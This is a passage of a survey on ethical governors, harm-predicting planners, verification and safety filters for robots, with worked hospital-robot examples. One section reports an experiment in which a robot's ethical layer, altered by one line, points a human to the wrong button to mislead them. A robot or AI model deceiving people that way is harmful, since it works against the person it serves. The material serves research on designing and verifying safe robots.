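In the first scenario, the drone detects enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator records that the drone has identified the target, that the target is in the kill zone and that it is close to a cultural landmark, because the system counts cemeteries as cultural landmarks. The cultural property prohibition therefore applies, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the constraint to the planner, without evaluating obligations or proportionality.

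In the second, the drone finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. At first no prohibition applies, but the obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the governor searches for a position to attack from. It rejects positions from which the attack would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals. It also rejects those from which the attack would damage the apartment building, because the harm would exceed the limit for the target's priority. It then permits the attack from a position that spares both buildings, although the attack may kill people in the taxi.

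The cultural rule protects a cemetery by ruling out any target near it, whatever the attack would damage, while the hospital rule depends on what the attack would damage, so a convoy near a hospital can still be a target. If the designers had written the hospital rule the same way as the cultural one, the governor would have blocked the attack on the convoy before the search began. Two engineers could therefore both claim to have encoded the protection of hospitals and still produce robots that act differently.

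In both missions the governor did what its rules required. But Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance, and Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that identifying targets accurately was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The missions therefore test the governor's logic but provide almost no evidence about whether a real drone would assert "close to a cultural landmark" at the right moment.

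The group also set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to block. They expected that on a deployed robot, constraints within the behaviours would filter out many such proposals before they reached the governor. Winfield, Michael and colleagues add in *Machine Ethics* that the group did not test the governor on real robots. Arkin described it as a proof of concept not intended for use in the field.

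### A governor for conversations

Arkin's next governor was for health care. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, leaving them with a blank expression that caregivers easily misread. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2017) describes a robot designed to monitor a patient and a caregiver together and intervene when the dignity of either is at risk.

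The 2009 governor had one output, permission to fire. A mediator has to choose among things to say and do, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules. The robot does nothing by default. When a violation makes a rule's condition true, an extra field in the rule, the response output, triggers an action.

| Rule | Type | Condition | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice exceeds their own average loudness by a set margin for a set time | Calms the patient |
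| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient uses more than a set number of offensive words | Calms the patient |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from murmurs such as "uh-huh" | Calms the patient |
| Withdrawal | Prohibition | The patient stays silent for longer than a set time | Encourages the patient to talk |
| Staying | Obligation | The patient's seat is empty for longer than a set time | Calls the patient back |
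| Safety | Obligation | The patient or the caregiver is at risk | Asks them to stop |

The time limits prevent false alarms. For example, a pressure sensor in the seat may briefly stop detecting the patient when they shift position, and the robot should not call them back when this happens. Shim and Arkin left the thresholds to be determined in later experiments. To apply the safety rule, the robot compares the current situation with a list of risks based on the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions.

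When several rules fire at once, the robot ranks them in an order set by an expert, with safety first, and chooses at random between rules of equal rank. It speaks only the line from the highest-ranked rule, but can add gestures from lower-ranked rules if they do not need the same motors. If a patient swears while reaching for a drug that once caused a bad reaction, the robot would say "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now" and might add a calming gesture for the swearing. The robot does not repeat an intervention that has failed to end a violation.

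In the 2009 design, prohibitions and obligations applied to the robot, but here they apply to the people it monitors, mostly the patient. Five of the six rules test the patient's conduct. The caregiver appears in only two, as the person interrupted and as someone who may be at risk. For every kind of intervention, the robot's listed gestures include turning its head to the patient. Arkin told Weng that the governor steps in when a patient or caregiver starts to yell, but the published yelling rule measures only the patient's voice. A caregiver who shouted at a silent patient could cause the robot to ask the patient why they were not talking. An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and warned that the interventions must not blame patients. Shim and Arkin then revised the rules and actions, though the six published rules still focus on the patient.

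Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes the test that followed, in which the team installed the governor on a humanoid robot, filmed its interventions and interviewed people aged 60 or over about the videos. According to Winfield and colleagues, the robot could detect how loudly the patient spoke, when the patient stood up and when the other person asked the patient to take a medicine. The four scenarios covered yelling, silence, leaving the room and safety, so none was dedicated to the rules on swearing or interrupting.

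The interviewers asked these viewers about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate. They did not measure whether the robot would improve a real relationship, and at the time of Weng's interview the team had not yet tested it with people who have Parkinson's.

### A learned risk score for robot arms

Both of these governors apply rules that people wrote by hand. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, March 2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that uses a neural network to estimate risk. "Neuro-symbolic" systems combine a neural network with explicit rules.

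The input is a sentence describing the arm's task. DistilBERT, a small language model, reads the sentence and outputs two probabilities, one that the action is acceptable and one that it is unsafe. The developers had trained it further on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor then calculates a risk score:

R = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − the larger probability) + 0.2 × the variance of the two probabilities

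If R is below a threshold τ, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise the governor overrides the command and moves the arm to a safe pose.

For a task that the network rates 90% likely to be unsafe, the score is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.624

Here 0.32 is the sample variance of 0.9 and 0.1, the version of variance that best fits the range of scores in the paper. The second and third terms are meant to account for the network's uncertainty, but both depend entirely on p(unsafe) because the two probabilities add up to 1. They also change in opposite directions, since the variance is zero when the probabilities are equal and greatest when one of them is 1. The score rises steadily from 0.10 when p(unsafe) is 0 to 0.70 when it is 1, so a threshold on R gives the same decisions as some threshold on p(unsafe) alone.

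The paper also describes the governor as reasoning about obligations, but its algorithm has no list of prohibitions, and its only rule is the comparison of R with τ. The 2009 governor could report that an attack would break the rule on cultural property, whereas this one can report only that the score was too high. An operator who disagreed would have no specific rule to examine or correct.

In the main test, the network correctly classified 2,039 (73%) of 2,782 descriptions that it had not trained on. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions as acceptable, a miss rate of 33%, and wrongly flagged 324 (22%) of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the governor a conservative filter, but a conservative filter would make more false alarms and fewer misses. A lower threshold would reduce the misses but stop more harmless tasks.

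The network also showed strong signs of memorising its training examples. During training, its error measure fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on those examples, but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on examples it had not trained on. The developers recognise this as overfitting and say the system needs to generalise better before large-scale use.

They then ran the governor on descriptions of simulated arm tasks with different levels of danger. They report that tasks involving possible physical harm consistently scored high, but they do not say how many tasks they tried or how many overrides were correct. They did not use a physical arm.

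The governor takes only text as input, so it works more like a check on whether to accept a job than like Arkin's gate in front of the actuators. Its developers present it as a layer above ordinary collision avoidance and plan to add cameras and proximity sensing. For now, it would give "take the dressings to bed 7" the same score at 10:00, while a nurse is treating the patient, as at 10:30, after the treatment is over.

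## Can the planning layer foresee and avoid harm itself?

An ethical governor can block a harmful command, but people can also be harmed because the robot fails to intervene. Suppose a person is walking towards an open stairwell while the robot continues its delivery. The governor may permit every motor command, and the person could still fall. To prevent this, the deliberative layer has to predict where the person is going, find an action that would change the outcome, and interrupt the delivery.

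Some researchers have built prediction into the controller, as a simulator that tries out each action before the robot takes it. Others use an existing planner and add rules about which of its plans the robot may choose.

### Simulating the next action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. It runs alongside the normal controller, so the robot can still drive without it. Each pass has five steps:

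1. A tracker supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next, along with the movements of the other people.
3. An action evaluator rates the danger of each predicted outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), separately for the robot and for the human.
4. A component called the safety/ethical logic applies a rule to these ratings.
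5. The robot's controller uses the result to select an action.

In the paper's example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. A low-speed collision rates 4 and a fall rates 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
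| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger ratings are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, although turning left or standing still carried no risk to itself. It would have done one of those if nobody had been near the hole.

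The rule considers the robot's own safety only when every action has the same rating for the human. Suppose the human is standing safely to the robot's right, so that "ahead right" rates 4 for the human and the other three actions rate 0. Because the ratings differ, the rule selects all three actions that rate 0, including one that sends the robot straight into the hole. To avoid this, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that it keeps the actions that are best for the human, then narrows these down to the ones that are best for the robot.

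Choosing the action with the lowest sum of the two ratings would be a different rule from the if-then rule. In the notes to a talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) describes "ahead right" as the action with the lowest combined rating, and in this table it is (8, against 10 for the next best). But if the collision were rated 6 for both the robot and the human, the total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let the human fall, while a robot following the if-then rule would still choose the collision.

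An engine like this could help the hospital robot when the linen cart narrows the corridor. If it simulated "follow the corridor" ten seconds ahead, it would predict that the robot would pass too close to the patient, and the robot could stop before entering the gap. The engine would still need to receive the cart's position and the patient's treatment status.

### Three trials with small robots

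Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was virtual, a square with 60-centimetre sides. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could not detect the hole, but it turned away from anything its infrared sensors picked up, so A could save it by getting in its way.

The engine started over every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each pass could simulate 300 seconds, enough to try about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Each action was a destination on a 6-by-5 grid of points around the hole and A's goal.

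With this many actions, the team replaced the hand-written ratings with a formula. A destination scored higher the closer it was to A's goal. When the simulation predicted danger to another robot, a stronger term favoured destinations near that robot. Dennis and colleagues note that the team chose weights that reproduced the priorities of the if-then rule, but the e-pucks did not run the rule itself.

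| Trial | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone, with the hole between it and its goal | A went around the hole every time |
| 2 | A, and H heading for the hole | A diverted H every time, then went on to its goal |
| 3 | A, with H and a third robot, H2, both heading for the hole from the same distance | In 33 runs, A saved both in 3, one in 16 and neither in 14 |

In the third trial, A therefore saved at least one robot in 58% of runs and both in 9%.

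An external camera system tracked the robots' positions. The simulator, the consequence engine and the action selection all ran on a laptop that communicated with A over WiFi. The team had programmed the model of the arena in advance, including the hole, and A could not respond to changes in its surroundings. H was also easy to predict and save, because it moved in a nearly straight line and always turned away from obstacles. A person looking at their phone might step around the robot and carry on towards the hole. The first two trials show that a simple robot can predict and prevent harm in real time when it has almost perfect information, but they do not test whether it could gather that information itself.

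### Why the robot dithered

A had enough time to save one of the others even in the 14 runs where it saved neither. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, says the videos showed A starting towards one robot, turning towards the other almost immediately, and losing so much time that both reached the hole.

The engine made a new choice every half second and kept no record of the last one. H and H2 were in almost equal danger, so a small change in position could reverse the order of their scores. At its top speed, A covered about 5 centimetres in half a second. If it headed for H after one choice and H2 after the next, it got little closer to either, while both moved 7 centimetres closer to the hole.

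The successes in this trial were partly luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier. A was then well on its way to the first robot before the other robot's danger affected the scores. In three runs it still had time to reach the second robot.

Starting afresh also let A correct its predictions on each pass. Its simulation assumed that H would keep to a straight line at a constant speed, which was never quite true, and these corrections made A's interceptions reliable in the second trial. A designer could keep the fresh predictions and still make the robot less likely to switch, for example by having it continue its current rescue unless that becomes impossible or another option becomes much better.

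Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought it should have an ethical basis and not just an engineering one. This is a good reason not to let programmers rank people, but a weaker reason to leave out commitment, meaning that the robot sticks with whichever one it starts to save. Commitment ranks nobody and only keeps the robot from wasting time, and saving either H or H2 would have been better than saving neither.

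### A humanoid version

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They added an ethical layer above a standard three-layer controller. In principle, this layer can check a goal ("deliver the package to room 221"), a task ("open the door") or a single movement, because it can translate goals and tasks into movements and simulate them.

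In the experiments, the layer only compared places to walk to. One robot again stood in for the human. The other had up to five options: two marked locations, one of them dangerous, and three points along the human's predicted path. It discarded any point it could not reach before the human did. The layer predicted the human's safety from d, the final distance in metres between the human and the dangerous location:

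safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the dangerous location, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and nearly 1 at 75 centimetres. If the human's safety was above 0.75 (the value at about 36 centimetres), the layer scored the option by the robot's safety and its obedience to orders. Otherwise it used the human's safety alone.

Vanderelst and Winfield used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test set of rules. The laws put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Four experiments used the same code:

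- With no order and no human in danger, the robot abandoned a goal at the dangerous location and went to the safe one.
- When the human ordered it to the dangerous location, it went.
- When the human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted them, even though this took it closer to the danger than the human.
- When the human ordered it elsewhere and then walked towards danger, it stopped the human before carrying out the order.

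The robots again relied on overhead cameras. The robot with the ethical layer moved at 8 centimetres per second and the other at 3, slow enough that running the layer about once a second was sufficient. At that rate, the hospital robot would travel a metre between checks, which is its entire safety margin.

The layer enforced the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This prevented noise in the scores from making the robot switch back and forth. None of the experiments put two humans in danger at once, so they do not show whether the margin would also stop the dithering. The margin might make matters worse, because two equally urgent rescues would score within 0.2 of each other and a robot that applied the rule literally would enforce neither. Comparing each new option with the robot's current choice would avoid this.

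Having five options instead of thirty saves computing time, but the robot can only carry out a rescue that is on the list. Dennis and Fisher point out that a controller that offers useful interception points has taken ethics into account before the ethical layer runs. In the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes a later version in which the layer can generate its own alternatives.

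Simulation is also limited to harms that a simulator can represent. Dennis and Fisher say it is unlikely to be enough for concerns such as privacy among families and health workers, or people's freedom to decide for themselves. For example, a simulator can predict whether the hospital robot will pass within a metre of bed 7, but not easily whether the patient would object to the robot's microphones picking up a conversation with a doctor.

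### One changed line of code

An ethical layer that can predict what helps a person can also predict what harms them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two NAO robots, one of them playing a human, in a version of the shell game, where a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. Only the robot with the ethical layer had information about which was correct. About once a second, the layer compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. Its predictions assumed that the human would go where the robot pointed.

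For each action, the layer predicted where both players would end up and gave each player a value between 0 and 1 that rose with that player's distance from the incorrect button. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that combined the human's value, q(human), and the robot's value, q(robot), into the value of the action.

| Version | Value of an action | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
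| Ethical | q(human) | Pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q(robot) | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | −q(human) | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

Suppose the human is walking towards the correct button. If the robot does nothing, the human's predicted value is about 1. If it points to the wrong button, the value falls to 0.08. The ethical version chooses the higher value and does nothing. The aggressive version negates the values, and because −0.08 is higher than −1, it misleads the human.

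Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent this kind of misuse. A robot could verify its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they doubt this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They therefore call for regulation and legislation.

The experiment supports a fairly narrow claim. The people who changed the line had written the code, and the game was so simple that a malicious programmer could have built the aggressive robot from scratch. Misuse becomes a greater concern as robots acquire better models of people, because those models are the difficult part to build and a misuser would already have them. A misplaced minus sign could also cause the same change by accident.

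The risk also depends on how much power the layer has. Disabling a governor that can only block actions returns the robot to its original behaviour, but reversing a layer that can also impose actions may make the robot work against the person it was supposed to help. This risk was still hypothetical in July 2025, when Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world.

### Ranking plans by what they violate

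A robot does not need its own simulator if its planner can report what each plan would involve. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes ETHAN, a system that uses this information to choose between plans. ETHAN makes the highest-level decisions in a hybrid controller. It is a BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs (what it holds to be true), desires (its goals) and intentions (what it is currently doing).

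ETHAN's designers assumed that engineers had already tested the robot's ordinary behaviour. ETHAN's ethical reasoning is for exceptional circumstances, when the agent may have to rely on new, untested plans. The planner labels each candidate plan with the ethical principles it would violate, and ETHAN ranks the plans.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions of an ethical principle and an ethical policy. An ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or let it become false, where φ might be "no person is hit". An ethical policy is a finite set of these principles ranked by seriousness, with ties allowed.

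To rank two plans, ETHAN sets aside the principles that both violate and compares each plan's most serious remaining violation. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If the two violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. A plan with no violations is better than any plan with violations.

In an example from Dennis's slides, an unmanned aircraft at an airport has three options:

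- turn left, which damages the aircraft and airport equipment;
- turn right, which damages the aircraft and risks hitting people;
- continue, which risks a collision with a manned aircraft.

Turning left and turning right both damage the aircraft, so the principle against damaging it does not help choose between them. Turning left is better because it also damages equipment, whereas turning right puts people at risk. Turning left is also better than continuing, which puts people at risk too. ETHAN therefore turns left, and its policy does not need to rank the two risks to people.

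The hospital robot could use the same method in front of the linen cart. Suppose its policy ranks keeping a metre from patients under treatment above keeping fire exits clear, and fire exits above punctuality. The robot can squeeze past the patient at 0.9 metres, or wait in front of a fire exit and arrive late. Waiting violates two principles and squeezing past violates only one, but the principle it violates ranks higher than the other two, so the robot waits. No number of late deliveries would change the result. *Formal Raising* (2026) ranks actions similarly, by counting violations at each level of priority from the top down.

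ETHAN's labels only record whether a plan violates a principle. Passing the patient at 0.9 metres and at 0.2 metres therefore count as equally bad, unless the policy has a separate principle for very close approaches. The ranking works with any kind of planner, including a language model, but only if the labels are correct.

### Planning under a moral constraint

ETHAN compares plans after the planner has produced them. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) instead puts the ethical rule inside the planning problem, so the planner looks for the best plan among those the rule allows.

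Their method applies to planning under uncertainty, where an action can have several possible results. The planner produces a policy, written π, which specifies an action for every state the robot might reach. (This is a different kind of policy from ETHAN's.) Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, summarise the system as three parts, ⟨D, E, ρ⟩:

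- D is an ordinary decision-making model. It lists the states and actions, the probability of each result of each action, the rewards, and the probability of starting in each state.
- E is the ethical context, the extra information that the chosen ethical theory needs, such as a list of forbidden states.
- ρ is the moral principle, a test that takes a whole policy and returns true or false.

The planner then solves

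maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true

where V(π) is the value of the policy for the robot's task.

For example, suppose the hospital robot has three policies, each valued at the negative of its travel time in seconds. The forbidden state is being within a metre of a patient under treatment, and ρ is true only if the probability of ever entering that state is zero.

| Policy | Value | Probability of entering the forbidden state | ρ |
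|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | −60 | 10% | False |
| Service corridor | −90 | 0% | True |
| Wait for the treatment to end | −300 | 0% | True |

The planner rejects the main corridor and chooses the service corridor, so the constraint costs 30 seconds.

A designer could instead keep all three policies and subtract a penalty for entering the forbidden state. With a penalty of 200, the main corridor would score −60 − 0.1 × 200 = −80, which beats the service corridor's −90, so the robot would take the risk. The penalty would have to exceed 300 for the robot to choose the service corridor. The moral constraint does not permit the robot to enter the forbidden state, however much time that would save.

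That strictness leaves the planner with no solution when no policy is completely safe. For example, staff might begin treating someone in the service corridor too, or next to where the robot waits. If the model then gives every policy even a small probability of entering the forbidden state, ρ is false for all of them. The designer would have to tolerate a small probability, such as 1%, or provide a fallback. ETHAN avoids this problem because it ranks the plans it has, however bad they are.

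A complete policy has an advantage over the consequence engine, which evaluates one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine cannot detect when an action that is harmless in itself will lead to a situation where every remaining action is unethical. A rule applied to the whole policy also covers the later steps, provided they are in the model. Under such a rule, the hospital robot would not enter a narrow corridor whose only exit leads past a patient.

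Svegliato and colleagues wrote versions of ρ for three ethical theories: divine command theory, which here is a list of forbidden states; prima facie duties, which hold unless stronger ones override them; and virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it displays. Their software library, *morality*, includes an example that combines a small grid world with a divine command constraint. The team tested the approach in simulations of autonomous driving and in a user study with experts in planning and robotics, so the evidence concerns the mathematics and ease of use. As with ETHAN, the result depends on whether the model matches the world. If D gives the service corridor a probability of 0% and the true figure is 5%, the planner will still certify it as moral.

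### What model checking can prove

Testing can only cover some of the situations a robot might meet. A model checker is a program that covers all of them, within limits, by working through every possible run of another program and determining whether a given property always holds. To keep the number of runs finite, engineers describe the world using simple statements that are either true or false.

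In an example from Dennis's slides, an agent's program contains the rules "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" and "if you believe there is a path, follow it". The checker runs the agent on all four combinations of having or lacking these two beliefs, and can confirm that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle.

ETHAN's developers used a checker called AJPF, which examines the agent's actual program code. They varied the situation in three ways:

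- They gave the agent unnamed plans with every combination of violated principles, and it always chose the least unethical one.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. The aircraft landed on a road only when no field was available.
- They varied whether each plan succeeded when the agent tried it, and the agent still always chose the least unethical option.

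Dennis and colleagues applied the same checker, AJPF, to the consequence engine. AJPF works on Java and the original engine was written in Python, so they wrote a new version with a simplified world, a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle, one robot and two humans. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. They did prove for each human that if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that they have fallen in.

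A second tool calculated probabilities for the same grid. One human never fell, but the other fell about 72% of the time, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner. This figure is weak evidence about the e-pucks, since the simulated robot could cross the whole grid in one step.

The team then tested the engine without a simulated or physical environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falling, the robot falling, the human colliding or the robot colliding. There are 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same outcome for every other action. This is stronger evidence about the engine's priorities than 33 runs with real robots could provide, but it applies to the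 rewritten version and not to the program that controlled the e-pucks.

A proof of this kind shows that the program follows its rules, not that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher (2024) give the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire. It used the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The developers gave "people are safe" a value of +10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. At night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights therefore counted as a bad consequence used to achieve a good one, so the system ruled out the evacuation.

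The benefits far outweighed the drawbacks, and each line of the encoding looked reasonable by itself. Developers could have proved that the system applied double effect correctly. Dennis and Fisher argue that developers should therefore also check specific scenarios where they know the right answer, such as "the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night". Having the people affected approve the rules isn't enough, because they could easily miss the same problem.

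Even a correct program with good rules can act on false information. The proof for ETHAN shows that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", as its developers put it. The checker supplies those beliefs and examines the choices that follow, but it does not examine the cameras, the classifier or the planner's labels that would produce the beliefs on a real robot. Recent work has the same limitation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF because it runs before the robot is in use and so does not slow it down. One property the paper suggests checking is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

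Engineers might prove that the hospital robot never chooses a route within a metre of anyone it believes to be a patient under treatment. If the treatment schedule is out of date, the robot may mistake the patient on the trolley for a visitor and pass half a metre away. The proof remains valid, because the route was acceptable given what the robot believed. The proof would at least help investigators, who could rule out a fault in how the robot chose its route and start with the schedule and the sensors.

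## Can constraints be enforced in the fast control loop?

A proof about the planner covers the route the robot chooses, but not the motor commands the reactive loop sends between plans. Engineers can also guarantee some rules in the reactive loop, as long as the rules can be applied with a few measurements and some arithmetic. One method switches the robot to a simpler controller when the normal one is about to break a rule. Another adjusts each command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe. Neither method depends on how the normal controller works, so that controller can be a neural network.

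### Switching to a backup controller

In run time assurance, a safety component monitors an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the approach using an automatic system in the F-16. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was the pilot in this case, but in a robot it might be a vision-language-action model.

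The Simplex architecture is a common form of run time assurance. It has a primary controller, which does the robot's normal work, and a backup controller, which only has to keep the robot safe, so it is easier to verify. A monitor determines which one controls the motors.

The monitor needs to distinguish between two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the robot is not currently breaking a rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the robot within the rules from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

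Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the robot's motion to calculate the state that this command would produce one cycle later.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller's command goes to the motors instead.

If the robot starts in the safe set, it stays there, because the monitor only passes commands that keep it there and the backup controller also keeps it there.

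The hospital robot's backup controller could apply full braking. The monitor would let the robot continue at full speed until it was about 1.5 metres from a patient under treatment, and the backup controller would then stop it about 1 metre from the patient.

For more complicated machines, the safe set may be too hard to calculate in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. The F-16 system works this way. The method resembles Winfield's consequence engine, but it simulates only the backup manoeuvre instead of comparing many possible actions.

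Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false alarm. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they were no longer comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel premature. From the results, the designers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Ward staff might likewise switch off a monitor that made a hospital robot brake hard for every visitor.

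Simplex also restricts the primary controller to states from which the backup can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to enlarge this set of states for mobile robots. They provide several backup controllers and work out the safe region for the current context while the robot runs. They report that their design maintained safety when they injected faults and also protected a robot whose primary controller had learned by imitating demonstrations.

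### Limiting each command with a barrier function

A control barrier function lets a safety filter intervene gradually. The designer writes a function h(x), where x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed. The robot is safe when

h(x) ≥ 0

so h works as a safety margin. The filter then requires every command to satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the command. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A simple choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant.

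When h is large, the margin may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinking approaches zero too. At h = 0 the margin cannot shrink, so h never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves this. If something pushes the robot out of the safe set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the filter requires the margin to grow again.

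Usually many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one nearest to what the normal controller wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all available commands u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The normal controller proposes u_des, and the filter sends u to the motors. If u_des already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. In the standard model of a robot's motion, ḣ depends linearly on u, so the calculation is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. According to the 2016 paper, controllers based on quadratic programs had already run on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars, at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second.

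### The hospital robot's margin

For the hospital robot heading straight towards a patient under treatment, the margin is

h = d − 1 − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the patient in metres, v is the robot's speed and a is its maximum braking, 1 m/s². The last term is the stopping distance. At 2 metres and 1 m/s, h = 2 − 1 − 0.5, so the robot has 0.5 metres in hand.

The filter works only if the formula includes the stopping distance. Without it, h would be d − 1, which shrinks at rate v. The command u sets the robot's acceleration, so it has no immediate effect on v, and the filter couldn't use it to immediately change how fast h shrinks.

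With the stopping distance included, the rate of change is

ḣ = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a)

where a negative u means braking. If the designer sets γ to 2 per second, the condition ḣ ≥ −2h becomes

u ≤ a(2h/v − 1)

With 0.5 metres in hand at 1 m/s, this gives u ≤ 0, so the robot may keep its speed but not accelerate. With 0.25 metres in hand at the same speed, it would have to brake at 0.5 m/s², and with nothing in hand it would have to brake at the full 1 m/s². If the normal controller keeps trying to drive at 1 m/s, the filter slows the robot like this:

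| Time | Distance to patient | Speed | Margin h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.53 m | 0.83 m/s | 0.18 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.19 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.07 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.03 m | 0.14 m/s | 0.02 m |

The robot never uses more than about three quarters of its braking power, and it creeps towards the 1-metre limit without crossing it. Under Simplex, it would continue at full speed for half a second and then brake as hard as it could for one second. It would end up in nearly the same place at nearly the same time, but the patient would probably find the sudden braking more alarming. A larger γ would make the filter brake later and harder, more like Simplex.

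Hobbs and colleagues found the same difference when they simulated both methods on a vehicle heading for a wall. Simplex switched abruptly from full acceleration to full braking, while the barrier filter slowed the vehicle gradually and was slightly more cautious. They associate Simplex with chattering, rapid switching of the command that wears out the actuators, but Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a disadvantage of safety filters. Implementation details probably matter more than the label. For example, a Simplex monitor chatters less if it keeps the backup controller active until the danger has clearly passed.

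These calculations assume that the filter has the current distance. But the person classifier's latest result can be 0.2 seconds old, and the robot moves 20 centimetres closer in that time. The filter then calculates a margin of 0.5 metres when the true margin is 0.3, and lets the robot keep its speed when it should be braking at 0.4 m/s². A Simplex monitor with the same delay would start braking when the measured distance is 1.5 metres but the true distance is 1.3, and the robot would stop 0.8 metres from the patient.

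A designer who knows the delay τ can subtract the distance the robot travels during it:

h = d − 1 − v²/(2a) − vτ

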